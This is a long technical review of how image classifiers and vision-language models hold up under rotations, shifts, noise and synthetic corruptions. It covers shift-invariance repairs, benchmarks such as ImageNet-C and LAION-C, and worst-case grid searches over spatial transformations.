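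In most other rows, accuracy falls partly because of the network's weakness and partly because the transformation removes part of the picture. Maheshwari used imgaug, a library for altering images. Its rotations and shifts leave empty areas, which it fills with black by default. A shift by half the width removes half the picture, and some of the objects with it, so no classifier could be expected to keep its accuracy.

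The rotation results partly separate the effect of empty corners from the effect of rotation itself. If Maheshwari rotated the pictures after cropping them to squares, which the paper doesn't specify, the empty corners cover 7% of the frame at 10°, 14% at 25°, 17% at 45° and nothing at 90°. From 25° to 45°, the empty area grows by only three percentage points, while ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 8.6. At 90°, the loss is 26.4 points even though no corners are empty. So the corners can't be the main cause of the loss at large angles, though they may account for much of the small loss at 10°.

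Accuracy also depends on which part of the picture is missing. A cutout half as high and half as wide as the picture lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.7 points, while a 25% sideways shift, which removes the same area from one edge, lowers it by 5.0. This is probably because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

Maheshwari also reports top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the classifier's first five choices. When images are rotated by 45°, ResNet-50 has a top-5 accuracy of 82.3% and a top-1 accuracy of 60.9%. The correct label ranks second to fifth for 21.5% of these images, up from 16.7% when they are upright, so in a fair number of the new errors the correct label is still among the top five.

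### Changes of rank

On clean images, ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50 by 0.4 points. When the images are rotated by 10°, it trails by 0.09 points, or 45 images in 50,000, which is well within sampling error. But the gap widens steadily, to 1.0 point at 45° and 3.2 at 90°, and rotating the images the other way gives the same pattern. With noise at 0.3, however, ViT-B/16 classifies 53% of images correctly, compared with 36% for ResNet-50, so which model is more robust depends on the transformation.

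Maheshwari took the ResNets and the transformers from different collections without holding their training constant, so the transformers' resistance to noise may not come from their design. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 designs trained with matching settings, and the five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional. ImageNet-C averages noise with blur, weather and compression, so this result doesn't directly contradict Maheshwari's noise rows, but it does make training a serious rival explanation.

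Model rankings can also change with severity within one kind of test. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests newer classifiers on image changes that grow in small steps from 0 to 2.5. Over that range, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, falls from 93% to 79%. A ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, falls only from 87% to 81% and overtakes ConvNeXt-Base just before severity 2. ConvNeXt-Base still has the higher average over all the steps, 89% to 86%, so a reader who saw only the averages would choose the worse model for the hardest conditions.

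### What the noise rows measured

Maheshwari's text describes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation "varying between 0 and" a maximum, such as 0.3 × 255. The tables call the same quantity a variance. These are three different tests:

- A fixed standard deviation of 0.3 × 255 is 76.5 brightness steps.
- A variance of 76.5 means a standard deviation of only 8.7 steps, which is faint noise.
- A standard deviation drawn from a range would give each picture its own level, so a single row would mix nearly clean pictures with badly degraded ones.

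The label "variance" is almost certainly a slip for "standard deviation". The imgaug documentation describes the noise setting as a standard deviation, and an example there uses the value 0.1 × 255, the same form as in Maheshwari's tables.

The reported accuracies don't fit the range. If the noise level were drawn evenly from 0 to 1.0, half the pictures would get a level below 0.5. ResNet-50 would classify 12.9% of those correctly, as in the 0.5 row, so its accuracy on the whole set would be at least 6.4%. The table reports 1.4%. Similarly, even draws from 0 to 0.4 would give at least 26.7%, based on the 0.3 row, but the table reports 21.9%. Each row most likely used one fixed standard deviation. The released code could confirm or refute this, but someone who read the column heading literally would conclude that ResNet-50 collapses under noise almost nine times weaker than the noise it probably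 received.

### Do the drops cast doubt on small gains?

New classifiers often beat old ones by a point or two of accuracy. If a rotation lowers the accuracy of both classifiers by five points, a two-point lead stays the same. Maheshwari is therefore wrong to compare the drop with the lead in arguing that a gain of a point or two may mean little if a 10° rotation lowers accuracy by more than a point.

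A table of transformed accuracies shows whether one network's lead over another persists across transformations. ResNet-152 leads ResNet-50 by 2.2 points on clean images, 2.6 at 10°, 5.0 at 45° and 11.7 with noise at 0.3. In Maheshwari's table, the lead falls below 2.2 points only with noise at 1.0, where both networks are nearly always wrong. This suggests that the gain on clean images understated ResNet-152's improvement over ResNet-50.

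ViT-B/16's 0.4-point lead over ResNet-50 supports the argument better, because it disappears under rotations of 10° or more, upside-down flips and shrinking to 50–80% of the original size. The tables therefore discredit some small gains, but the size of the accuracy drops doesn't show which ones.

### Changes that cancel out

Maheshwari published only the grid's row totals, so the results for individual photographs could vary widely. ResNet-50 gets 805 fewer photographs right at 10° than upright, but it may have missed 5,805 that it got right upright and gained 5,000 that it had missed. It scores 76.1% upright and 74.5% with the photographs turned 10° in either direction, so the share it gets right all three times could be anywhere from 25.1% to 74.5%.

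A small drop in accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. Moving a picture by 2% of its width, about four pixels, lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points. Azulay and Weiss counted changed predictions in six convolutional networks after moving each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel, always in the same way, without searching for a harmful change.

Moving a crop of ordinary size changed the top prediction of the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 for 6.1% of the pictures. Shrinking each picture to about 100 pixels and placing it on a black background before moving it raised this to 20%. For the version of ResNet-50 in Keras, another software package, the figures were 14% and 29%. Enlarging the small picture by one pixel had a similar kind of effect.

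Accuracy doesn't reflect most changes in individual labels, since gains offset losses and a switch from one wrong label to another doesn't count. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measured "consistency", the probability that a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of a picture. ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.2% and a consistency of 89.2%. Both copies come from the same range of random shifts, so their expected accuracies are identical, but their labels disagree for 10.8% of the pairs.

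Training on shifted images can remove the accuracy loss while leaving some predictions inconsistent. Zhang first trained VGG13, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without shifted images. It scored 91.6% on centred images and 87.4% on randomly shifted ones, so a table of accuracies would have shown the problem. When shifted images were added to the training, it scored 93.4% and 93.8%. The accuracy loss was gone, but in 3.4% of pairs, two shifted copies of the same image still got different labels.

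### How subsampling makes a network sensitive to one pixel

Convolution should prevent an object's position from affecting how a network classifies it. Each filter slides across the picture, so moving an object moves the filter's responses without changing them. Many networks end by averaging each filter's responses over all positions, which should remove the information about where the object was.

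The problem comes from subsampling, which means keeping only some of a network's responses, for example every second one. Most networks do this repeatedly to save computation. Zhang illustrates the effect by applying max-pooling to a row of eight numbers that wraps round at its ends. Max-pooling is a common operation that takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood and then discards some of the results.

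| Step | Original | Shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Larger of each number and the next | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| Every second value kept | 0 1 0 1 (sum 2) | 1 1 1 1 (sum 4) |
| Blurred, then every second value kept | 0.5 1 0.5 1 (sum 3) | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 (sum 3) |

After the second step the two rows are still shifted copies of each other. After the third they have different sums, so a network that averages over positions would get a different average for each. A shift by two places would have left the sums equal. Over many layers the thinning factors multiply, and Azulay and Weiss put the total for InceptionResNetV2 at 60 in each direction, so exact invariance can be expected for only one shift in 3,600.

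Blurring helps because neighbouring values become similar, so less depends on which of them survive. Azulay and Weiss give the exact condition. Let r(x) be a filter's response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. Suppose that the kept values are enough to reconstruct all the others through some fixed interpolating function B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Adding up over every position gives

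Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is a constant. Shifting the picture leaves the sum on the left unchanged, so it must leave the sum of the kept values unchanged too. By the sampling theorem, such a reconstruction is possible when the network keeps at least two values for each cycle of the finest pattern in the response.

The next layer can undo the repair. Suppose it sets every value below 0.8 to zero. The blurred rows in the table then become 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 0, which sum to 2 and 0. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example and conclude that blurring guarantees invariance only in a network without such nonlinear steps, but every useful classifier has them.

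Training on random crops doesn't close the gap either, because it makes the networks robust to shifts mainly in pictures like those they trained on. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was near zero for pictures that closely resembled training images, but approached 30% for the least typical ones. An average over the whole test set also hides this difference.

### Repairs and their limits

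Zhang added a blur before most of the subsampling steps in standard networks and retrained them. With the strongest blur, ResNet-50's consistency rose from 89.2% to 91.3% and its clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The accuracy gain was surprising because blurring removes detail. Doubling the number of layers raised consistency by only 0.6 points.

In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures surrounded by black and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the labels. They called blurring a partial solution.

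*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposed choosing the surviving values by their size instead of their position. In the example above, the network would compare the two sets of every second value and keep the one with larger values, which is 1 1 1 1 for both inputs. This gives exact invariance, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. When a real camera turns, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new comes into view instead.

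Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much that difference matters. They cut slightly different crops from 1,000 larger photographs, keeping the object fully visible. Moving the crop by one pixel changed ResNet-50's label 5.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for AFC, a network designed to be invariant to circular shifts. Their own method, which needs no retraining, scores every smaller crop inside the picture with a fixed filter and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. When the picture shifts, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the classifier receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, a large transformer, this reduced label changes from 2.4% to 0.5% but also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

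Transformers have the problem too, because a shift moves detail across the borders between patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt a transformer called XCiT-Small to remove the sources of shift sensitivity, which required more computation. The original scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 82.0% compared with 81.8% for the rebuilt version. But under random circular shifts by whole pixels, the predicted label stayed the same for 91.4% of pictures with the original and 99.5% with the rebuilt version.

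Whether a fix for shifts also helps with other transformations depends on how it works. With Zhang's blurring, ResNet-50 changed its label between neighbouring ImageNet-P frames 17% less often under both rotation and scaling. Blurring makes the network depend less on the exact position of fine detail, which every small movement changes. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* instead averages responses over positions. This greatly improved accuracy on shifted images but did not significantly improve it under rotation or scaling, and one of the modified networks handled rotation worse than the original.

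## Do these tests still work for models trained on web-scale data?

When ImageNet-C appeared in 2019, most classifiers learned only from ImageNet's training photographs, in which heavy noise, fog and compression are rare. A good score therefore suggested that a classifier could cope with unfamiliar kinds of damage. Many current models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, in which blur, noise and compression are common. Their developers can't follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, because nobody has checked every picture.

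The accuracies remain valid. If a model classifies 70% of blurred test images correctly, someone who expects similar blur can use that figure whether or not the model has trained on blurred pictures. But it is doubtful that the figure shows the model will do well on damage it has never seen.

### Training on lookalikes

Keeping the exact test corruptions out of the training data isn't enough to make them unfamiliar to the model, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures altered in various ways, but not with motion blur, and then tested them on motion-blurred pictures. Changing the colours of the training pictures didn't help, but geometric changes such as sideways shifts reduced the error considerably. The training method overlaid several altered copies of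 each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

To measure this kind of resemblance, they described each alteration t by the average change it causes in a network's internal features:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

where f̂(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test corruption c is then

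MSD = the minimum, over sampled training alterations a, of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest training alteration counts, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. If large models behave the same way, web data needn't contain many noisy pictures to spoil the test. One picture in a thousand would be 400,000 of the 400 million used to train CLIP.

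Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error on the corruption and the distance from its training alterations to that corruption was above 0.6. They then wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, and set their strengths so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 with different training alterations.

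| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix (overlaid mixtures of common alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian each lower the error on ImageNet-C by about nine points. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of that gain, lowering the error by 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian lowers it by only 1.1. Most of Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C therefore came from its similarity to the benchmark.

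A larger network pretrained on web pictures had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions, so it kept nearly all its lead over the standard ResNet-50. Web training may teach a more general resistance to corruption. But the web may also contain pictures that resemble the new corruptions, since Mintun and colleagues chose them to be unlike ImageNet-C, not unlike web pictures.

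### Six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to be unfamiliar even to models trained on the web. They named it after LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web pictures. They sorted 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, and applied six artificial distortions at five levels each, giving 131,040 test images. They tuned the levels so that, at the hardest one, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

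They tested 58 vision models, but not every analysis included all of them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels for an old convolutional network and the highest-scoring model, along with the best human result. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | ResNet-50 | EVA-Giant | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace small tiles | 28.0% | 48.8% | 58.0% |
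| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments replace all detail | 18.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and colour channels separate | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | 23.4% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes cover the picture | 21.2% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs cover it | 7.0% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
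| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 55.2% |

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is more familiar to web-trained models than LAION-C. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. This shows that LAION contains such pictures, but not how many.

Strong models score close together on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, but remain spread out on LAION-C itself. This makes LAION-C better for telling them apart, but the spread is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar. A distortion can be hard because it is new or because it destroys more of the picture, and covering 90% of an object would be hard however often a model had seen it.

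The remaining evidence is a distance between whole collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance. It is calculated by passing both collections through a network, here a version of CLIP, and fitting a multidimensional bell curve to each set of features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ is the mean of the features, Σ their covariance matrix and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. Part of each distance may come from subject matter, since ImageNet's photographs differ from typical web pictures even before anyone distorts them. The distance also depends on averages, whereas Mintun and colleagues found that the closest training examples matter most. A few thousand mosaics among billions of pictures would hardly change it, but they might be enough to teach a model about mosaics.

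### People against models

The human results come from 19 students, who gave 11,400 responses in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student saw five blocks of 60 images with one distortion and apparently five more with another. If so, no student saw all six distortions, and the 55.2% in the table must combine the best scores of different people. The participants averaged 47.0%.

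EVA-Giant, a large vision transformer, beats the best human average by 12 points. Its lead comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The best human result is higher on the other three, although a related model, EVA02-Large, scores 58.2% on vertical lines and 78.2% on glitched images. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people easily beat models on distorted images a few years earlier.

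The models don't seem to do it the way people do. Li and colleagues compared which images people and models get wrong, using

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. The values between models and people were no higher than about 0.45. For two observers who are each right 60% of the time, chance would produce agreement on 52% of images, and a κ of 0.45 means agreement on 74%. At the strongest level, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then use the background. That would still be a correct answer on the benchmark, but it wouldn't help with an object in an unusual place.

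### Exposure or ability?

LAION-C also directly measures how much training on a distortion raises accuracy. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a transformer pretrained on LAION, and trained it further on 336,000 photographs with the benchmark's own distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, including increases from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Familiarity with a distortion can therefore add 30 points, three times the gap between ViT-H and EVA-Giant, so a high score on a familiar corruption is weak evidence of general ability.

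ImageNet-C can still help to separate strong models from weak ones, even if it exaggerates how well they would handle something new. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall's τ of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that the benchmarks agree on which of two models is better for 83% of pairs. Such agreement would be surprising if ImageNet-C scores depended only on exposure to its particular corruptions. The most likely explanation is that some models are better on most images, distorted or not.

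LAION-C may not be free of exposure either, because a distortion absent from the training pictures can still resemble something in the training method. The two EVA models and two BEiT v2 models in the main results learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures. On the stickers distortion, which covers the photograph with square patches, these four score between 35% and 53%, while none of the other 12 image classifiers exceeds 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain models' success with hidden objects. The benefit seems narrow, because both BEiT v2 models score below 12% on geometric shapes, worse than ResNet-50.

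The benchmark will also become less reliable over time because its images are public. Models trained on web pictures collected since 2025 may have seen them, even though Li and colleagues asked that nobody train on them. They also tested two general-purpose chat models on a subset of 48,000 distorted images. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Both models are several generations old as of December 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how their makers' current models would perform.

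### Familiar damage still costs accuracy

A model can still misclassify altered pictures even if it saw similar alterations in training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models under nine common alterations in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. These models turn each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs can use. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the label whose text embedding is closest to the picture's. DINOv2 doesn't embed text, so classification requires training a small extra layer on top. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the strongest model of each family, averaged over the tested strengths of alteration.

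| Alteration | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 with a trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

CLIP loses 9.4 points under glass blur, the largest loss in the table. DINOv2 loses only 3.7, but it has almost four times as many parameters and a layer trained on ImageNet labels, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of pretraining is better. CLIP loses little under noise, but the noise is mild. Its greatest standard deviation is 0.10, between the two weakest severities of ImageNet-C, so the result doesn't show that CLIP would handle stronger noise. The rarity of a corruption in web images doesn't fully explain the losses either. Out-of-focus photographs are common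 on the web, yet CLIP loses 8.3 points under defocus blur and only 2.4 under fog.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether changes in the embedding can predict the loss of accuracy without any labels. Let P(x, k) be picture x altered at strength k, and let f(P(x, k)) be its embedding, scaled to length 1. Their cosine measure uses the two strengths whose embeddings differ most:

R_cos = ½ ( 1 − the minimum over k₁, k₂ of cos( f(P(x, k₁)), f(P(x, k₂)) ) )

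A second measure, R_euc, is half the largest Euclidean distance between any two of the embeddings. For vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so R_euc is the square root of R_cos and adds no information. The preferred measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. The difference shows when the embeddings spread out evenly in several directions. For example, three embeddings spaced equally around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so R_cos is 0.75, while DivergenceRadius is 1, its maximum.

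In practice, the two measures perform almost equally well. Across the nine alterations, the correlation between average embedding change and average loss of accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the dataset, model and measure. Someone with unlabelled pictures could therefore estimate which alterations will reduce a given model's accuracy most. However, each correlation is based on only nine points for a single model.

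Comparing different models this way would be riskier because, as with flip probability, a model whose output doesn't depend on the picture gets a perfect score of zero. Liu and colleagues came close to producing such a model when they trained CLIP only to give compressed and uncompressed versions of a picture similar embeddings. DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01, but accuracy on clean images fell to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also trained CLIP to keep its original embeddings, giving both goals equal weight, accuracy stayed at 68.0%.

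### Artificial damage and natural change

People usually run corruption tests because they care about real photographs, which also differ from the training pictures in subject, style and setting. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether resistance to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. It often carried over little or not at all, and most robustness techniques gave no benefit on the natural changes tested. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the loss in accuracy.

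Also in 2020, Dan Hendrycks and a different group of co-authors reached a conflicting conclusion. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right. If training helps only with corruptions similar to the alterations used in training, then artificial corruptions should predict performance on a foggy road or with a cheap camera if they resemble those conditions, but not otherwise. The two groups used different artificial and natural test sets, so they could easily have got different answers. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this explanation on real photographs, but it fits their results and gives a practical reason to choose corruptions that resemble the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

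Web-scale training makes it harder to tell whether resistance to synthetic corruptions helps models handle natural changes. Varied web data improves performance on natural changes and also makes ImageNet-C's corruptions familiar. Scores on both can therefore rise together across models even if resistance to artificial blur doesn't help models handle new scenes. A fair test would compare models whose training sets are equally varied and differ only in how many corrupted images they contain.

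### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question, and reply in words. Testers usually give them multiple-choice questions, alter only the picture and measure accuracy as before. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, with 49 kinds of alteration. Nine of them answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, without writing out their reasoning first. Strong darkening lowered their average accuracy by only 1.6 points, and noise and compression often had little effect. But the mildest glass blur lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points, and the strongest setting of "upsample", a resampling operation, lowered individual models' accuracy by up to 34 points.

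Some of these models would get many answers right without the pictures, so Saxena and colleagues also tested them with the pictures removed. Accuracy on MMBench fell by 46.7 points on average. They divide each model's loss from an alteration by its loss from removing the pictures. By this measure, the strongest upsampling destroys about 66% of the benefit of having a picture. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, removing the pictures lowers accuracy by only 11.9 points, so a small loss from altering them may mean that the models weren't relying on them.

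Altering an image is also more likely to change the correct answer when the test asks questions about the image instead of asking for a class label. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, but mirroring reverses written words and changes the answer to "what is on the left?", and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Mirroring lowered ResNet-50's score on ImageNet by only 0.2 points. On MMBench, mirroring lowered scores by 6.9 points, inverting the colours by 10.1 and turning the pictures upside down by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers throughout, so some of the MMBench losses may be correct replies that were counted as errors.

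In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how individual answers changed under corruption. They selected 849 questions on which three small models had changed their answers, then tested 13 models on them with 19 corruptions at five severities. Average accuracy losses ranged from 4 to 11.5 points, higher than they would be on an ordinary test because of how the questions were selected. Over all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 7.2 points.

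The most recent results, from November 2026, show small and irregular effects. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports accuracy on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, under blur, noise, compression and poor exposure, each at three strengths. Without repair or adaptation, accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 61.3% across all 15 combinations. It was lowest under strong blur, but under overexposure it rose from 56.8% at the mildest setting to 60.5% at the strongest.

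Results on rotation need particular care, because some tests measure whether a model can name the angle of rotation rather than recognize the rotated object. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and asked models to name the angle. On the 50 photographs that people also judged, GPT-5 was right for 100% of upright pictures and 81% of upside-down ones, but only 41% at 90° and 59% at 270°. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%, 72%, 50% and 40%, in the same order. People scored at least 97% at every angle, and guessing would give 25%.

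RotBench tests whether a model can name the angle of a rotated image, so these figures don't show that GPT-5 fails to recognise a dog lying on its side. A classifier whose output was the same at every angle would lose no accuracy in a rotation test, but it could only guess on RotBench because it would have no information about the angle.

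## How far does accuracy fall when the worst rotation or shift is chosen for each image?

A table of transformed accuracies gives every photograph the same rotation. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues used similar rotations and shifts but looked for the most damaging combination for each photograph separately. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for their 299-pixel ImageNet pictures. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

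u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The angle θ and the two shifts δu and δv therefore specify each transformation in the set. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, spaced 2° apart, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all 775 combinations. The resulting score, called grid accuracy below, is the worst-case accuracy over this finite list.

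The table gives their results for networks with standard training, including a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift per image | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst shift in the grid, no rotation | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Worst rotation in the grid, no shift | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
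| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Testing each image with one random change estimates average-case accuracy. On ImageNet, this estimate is 12.6 points below clean accuracy, while grid accuracy is 44.5 points below. Because the grid includes the unaltered image, the 44.5-point drop is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered but misclassifies at some other grid point.

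The rotation row shows that accuracy at fixed angles is a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. Maheshwari's ResNet-50, which came from a different collection of trained networks, still classified 60.9% of ImageNet correctly with every picture turned by 45°. Choosing the worst angle for each picture lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 here to 45.0%, although no angle exceeded 30°.

### Where the failures lie

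An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at every grid point. If the same images failed at every point, as with classifier B in the earlier example, grid accuracy on ImageNet would be close to the average-case figure of 63.4%. If failures at different points were independent, the probability of an image being classified correctly at all 775 points would be 0.634⁷⁷⁵, which is effectively zero. The measured grid accuracy is 31.4%, between these two extremes.

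The CIFAR-10 network is much closer to classifier A. It is right for 60.9% of random transformations, but it misclassifies 97.2% of the images under at least one transformation in the grid. On MNIST, the network is wrong for only 5.8% of random transformations, but it misclassifies 74% of the digits under at least one transformation in the grid. If the random draws and the grid are about equally hard, the network misclassifies those digits at only about 8% of the grid points on average.

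Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the angles at which the ImageNet networks misclassified each of 50 random pictures. These angles differed between pictures and didn't form a single range. A network may misclassify a picture at one angle, get it right at a larger one and misclassify it again at a still larger one, so testing only the largest angles isn't enough.

Combining rotations and shifts causes errors that neither causes alone. On MNIST, the worst shift lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and the worst rotation lowers it by 28.3. Even if these errors fell on different digits, 61.5% of digits would still be classified correctly in both tests. Only 26.0% are classified correctly across the full grid of combined rotations and shifts, so at least 35% of the digits are misclassified only when they are rotated and shifted together.

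### Three ways to search

Searching the full grid takes 775 runs of the network per image, or nearly 39 million for ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Engstrom and colleagues compared this search with two others that need less computation.

One search follows the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. It starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 steps. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change with each of the three parameters and moves them slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The other search, worst-of-k, tries k random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs only the network's outputs, whereas calculating gradients requires access to the network's internal workings.

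| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random try | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy slightly less than a single randomly chosen rotation and shift. Plots of the loss against angle and shift suggest that this is because the loss has many low peaks, and the gradient search stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but the loss has large flat areas where the gradient gives the search no direction to follow.

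Gradient searches work far better on pixel values, where different peaks tend to have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low peaks are a serious obstacle when there are only three parameters, because the search has few directions in which to escape them. Having so few parameters also makes a full grid search practical.

The success of random tries follows from the per-image success rate s(i), the probability that the network is right about image i after a random transformation. If an image counts only when all k tries are right, the expected accuracy is

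(1/n) Σᵢ s(i)ᵏ

At k = 1, this is the average-case accuracy. As k grows, every image with s(i) below 1 is eventually misclassified, but images that rarely fail take many tries. An image that fails at 1% of the transformations has a 90% chance of being classified correctly on all of ten random tries, and a 0.04% chance on all of 775. Ten tries therefore find most of the failures on CIFAR-10, where failures are common, but miss many on MNIST.

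A poor search can also make a defence look much better than it is. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 89.9% when a gradient search chose the transformations and 69.7% when a grid search did.

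### Between the grid points

The grid can still miss failures between its points, so Yang and colleagues retested nine networks with 7,500 combinations of ten shifts in each direction and 75 angles. Accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

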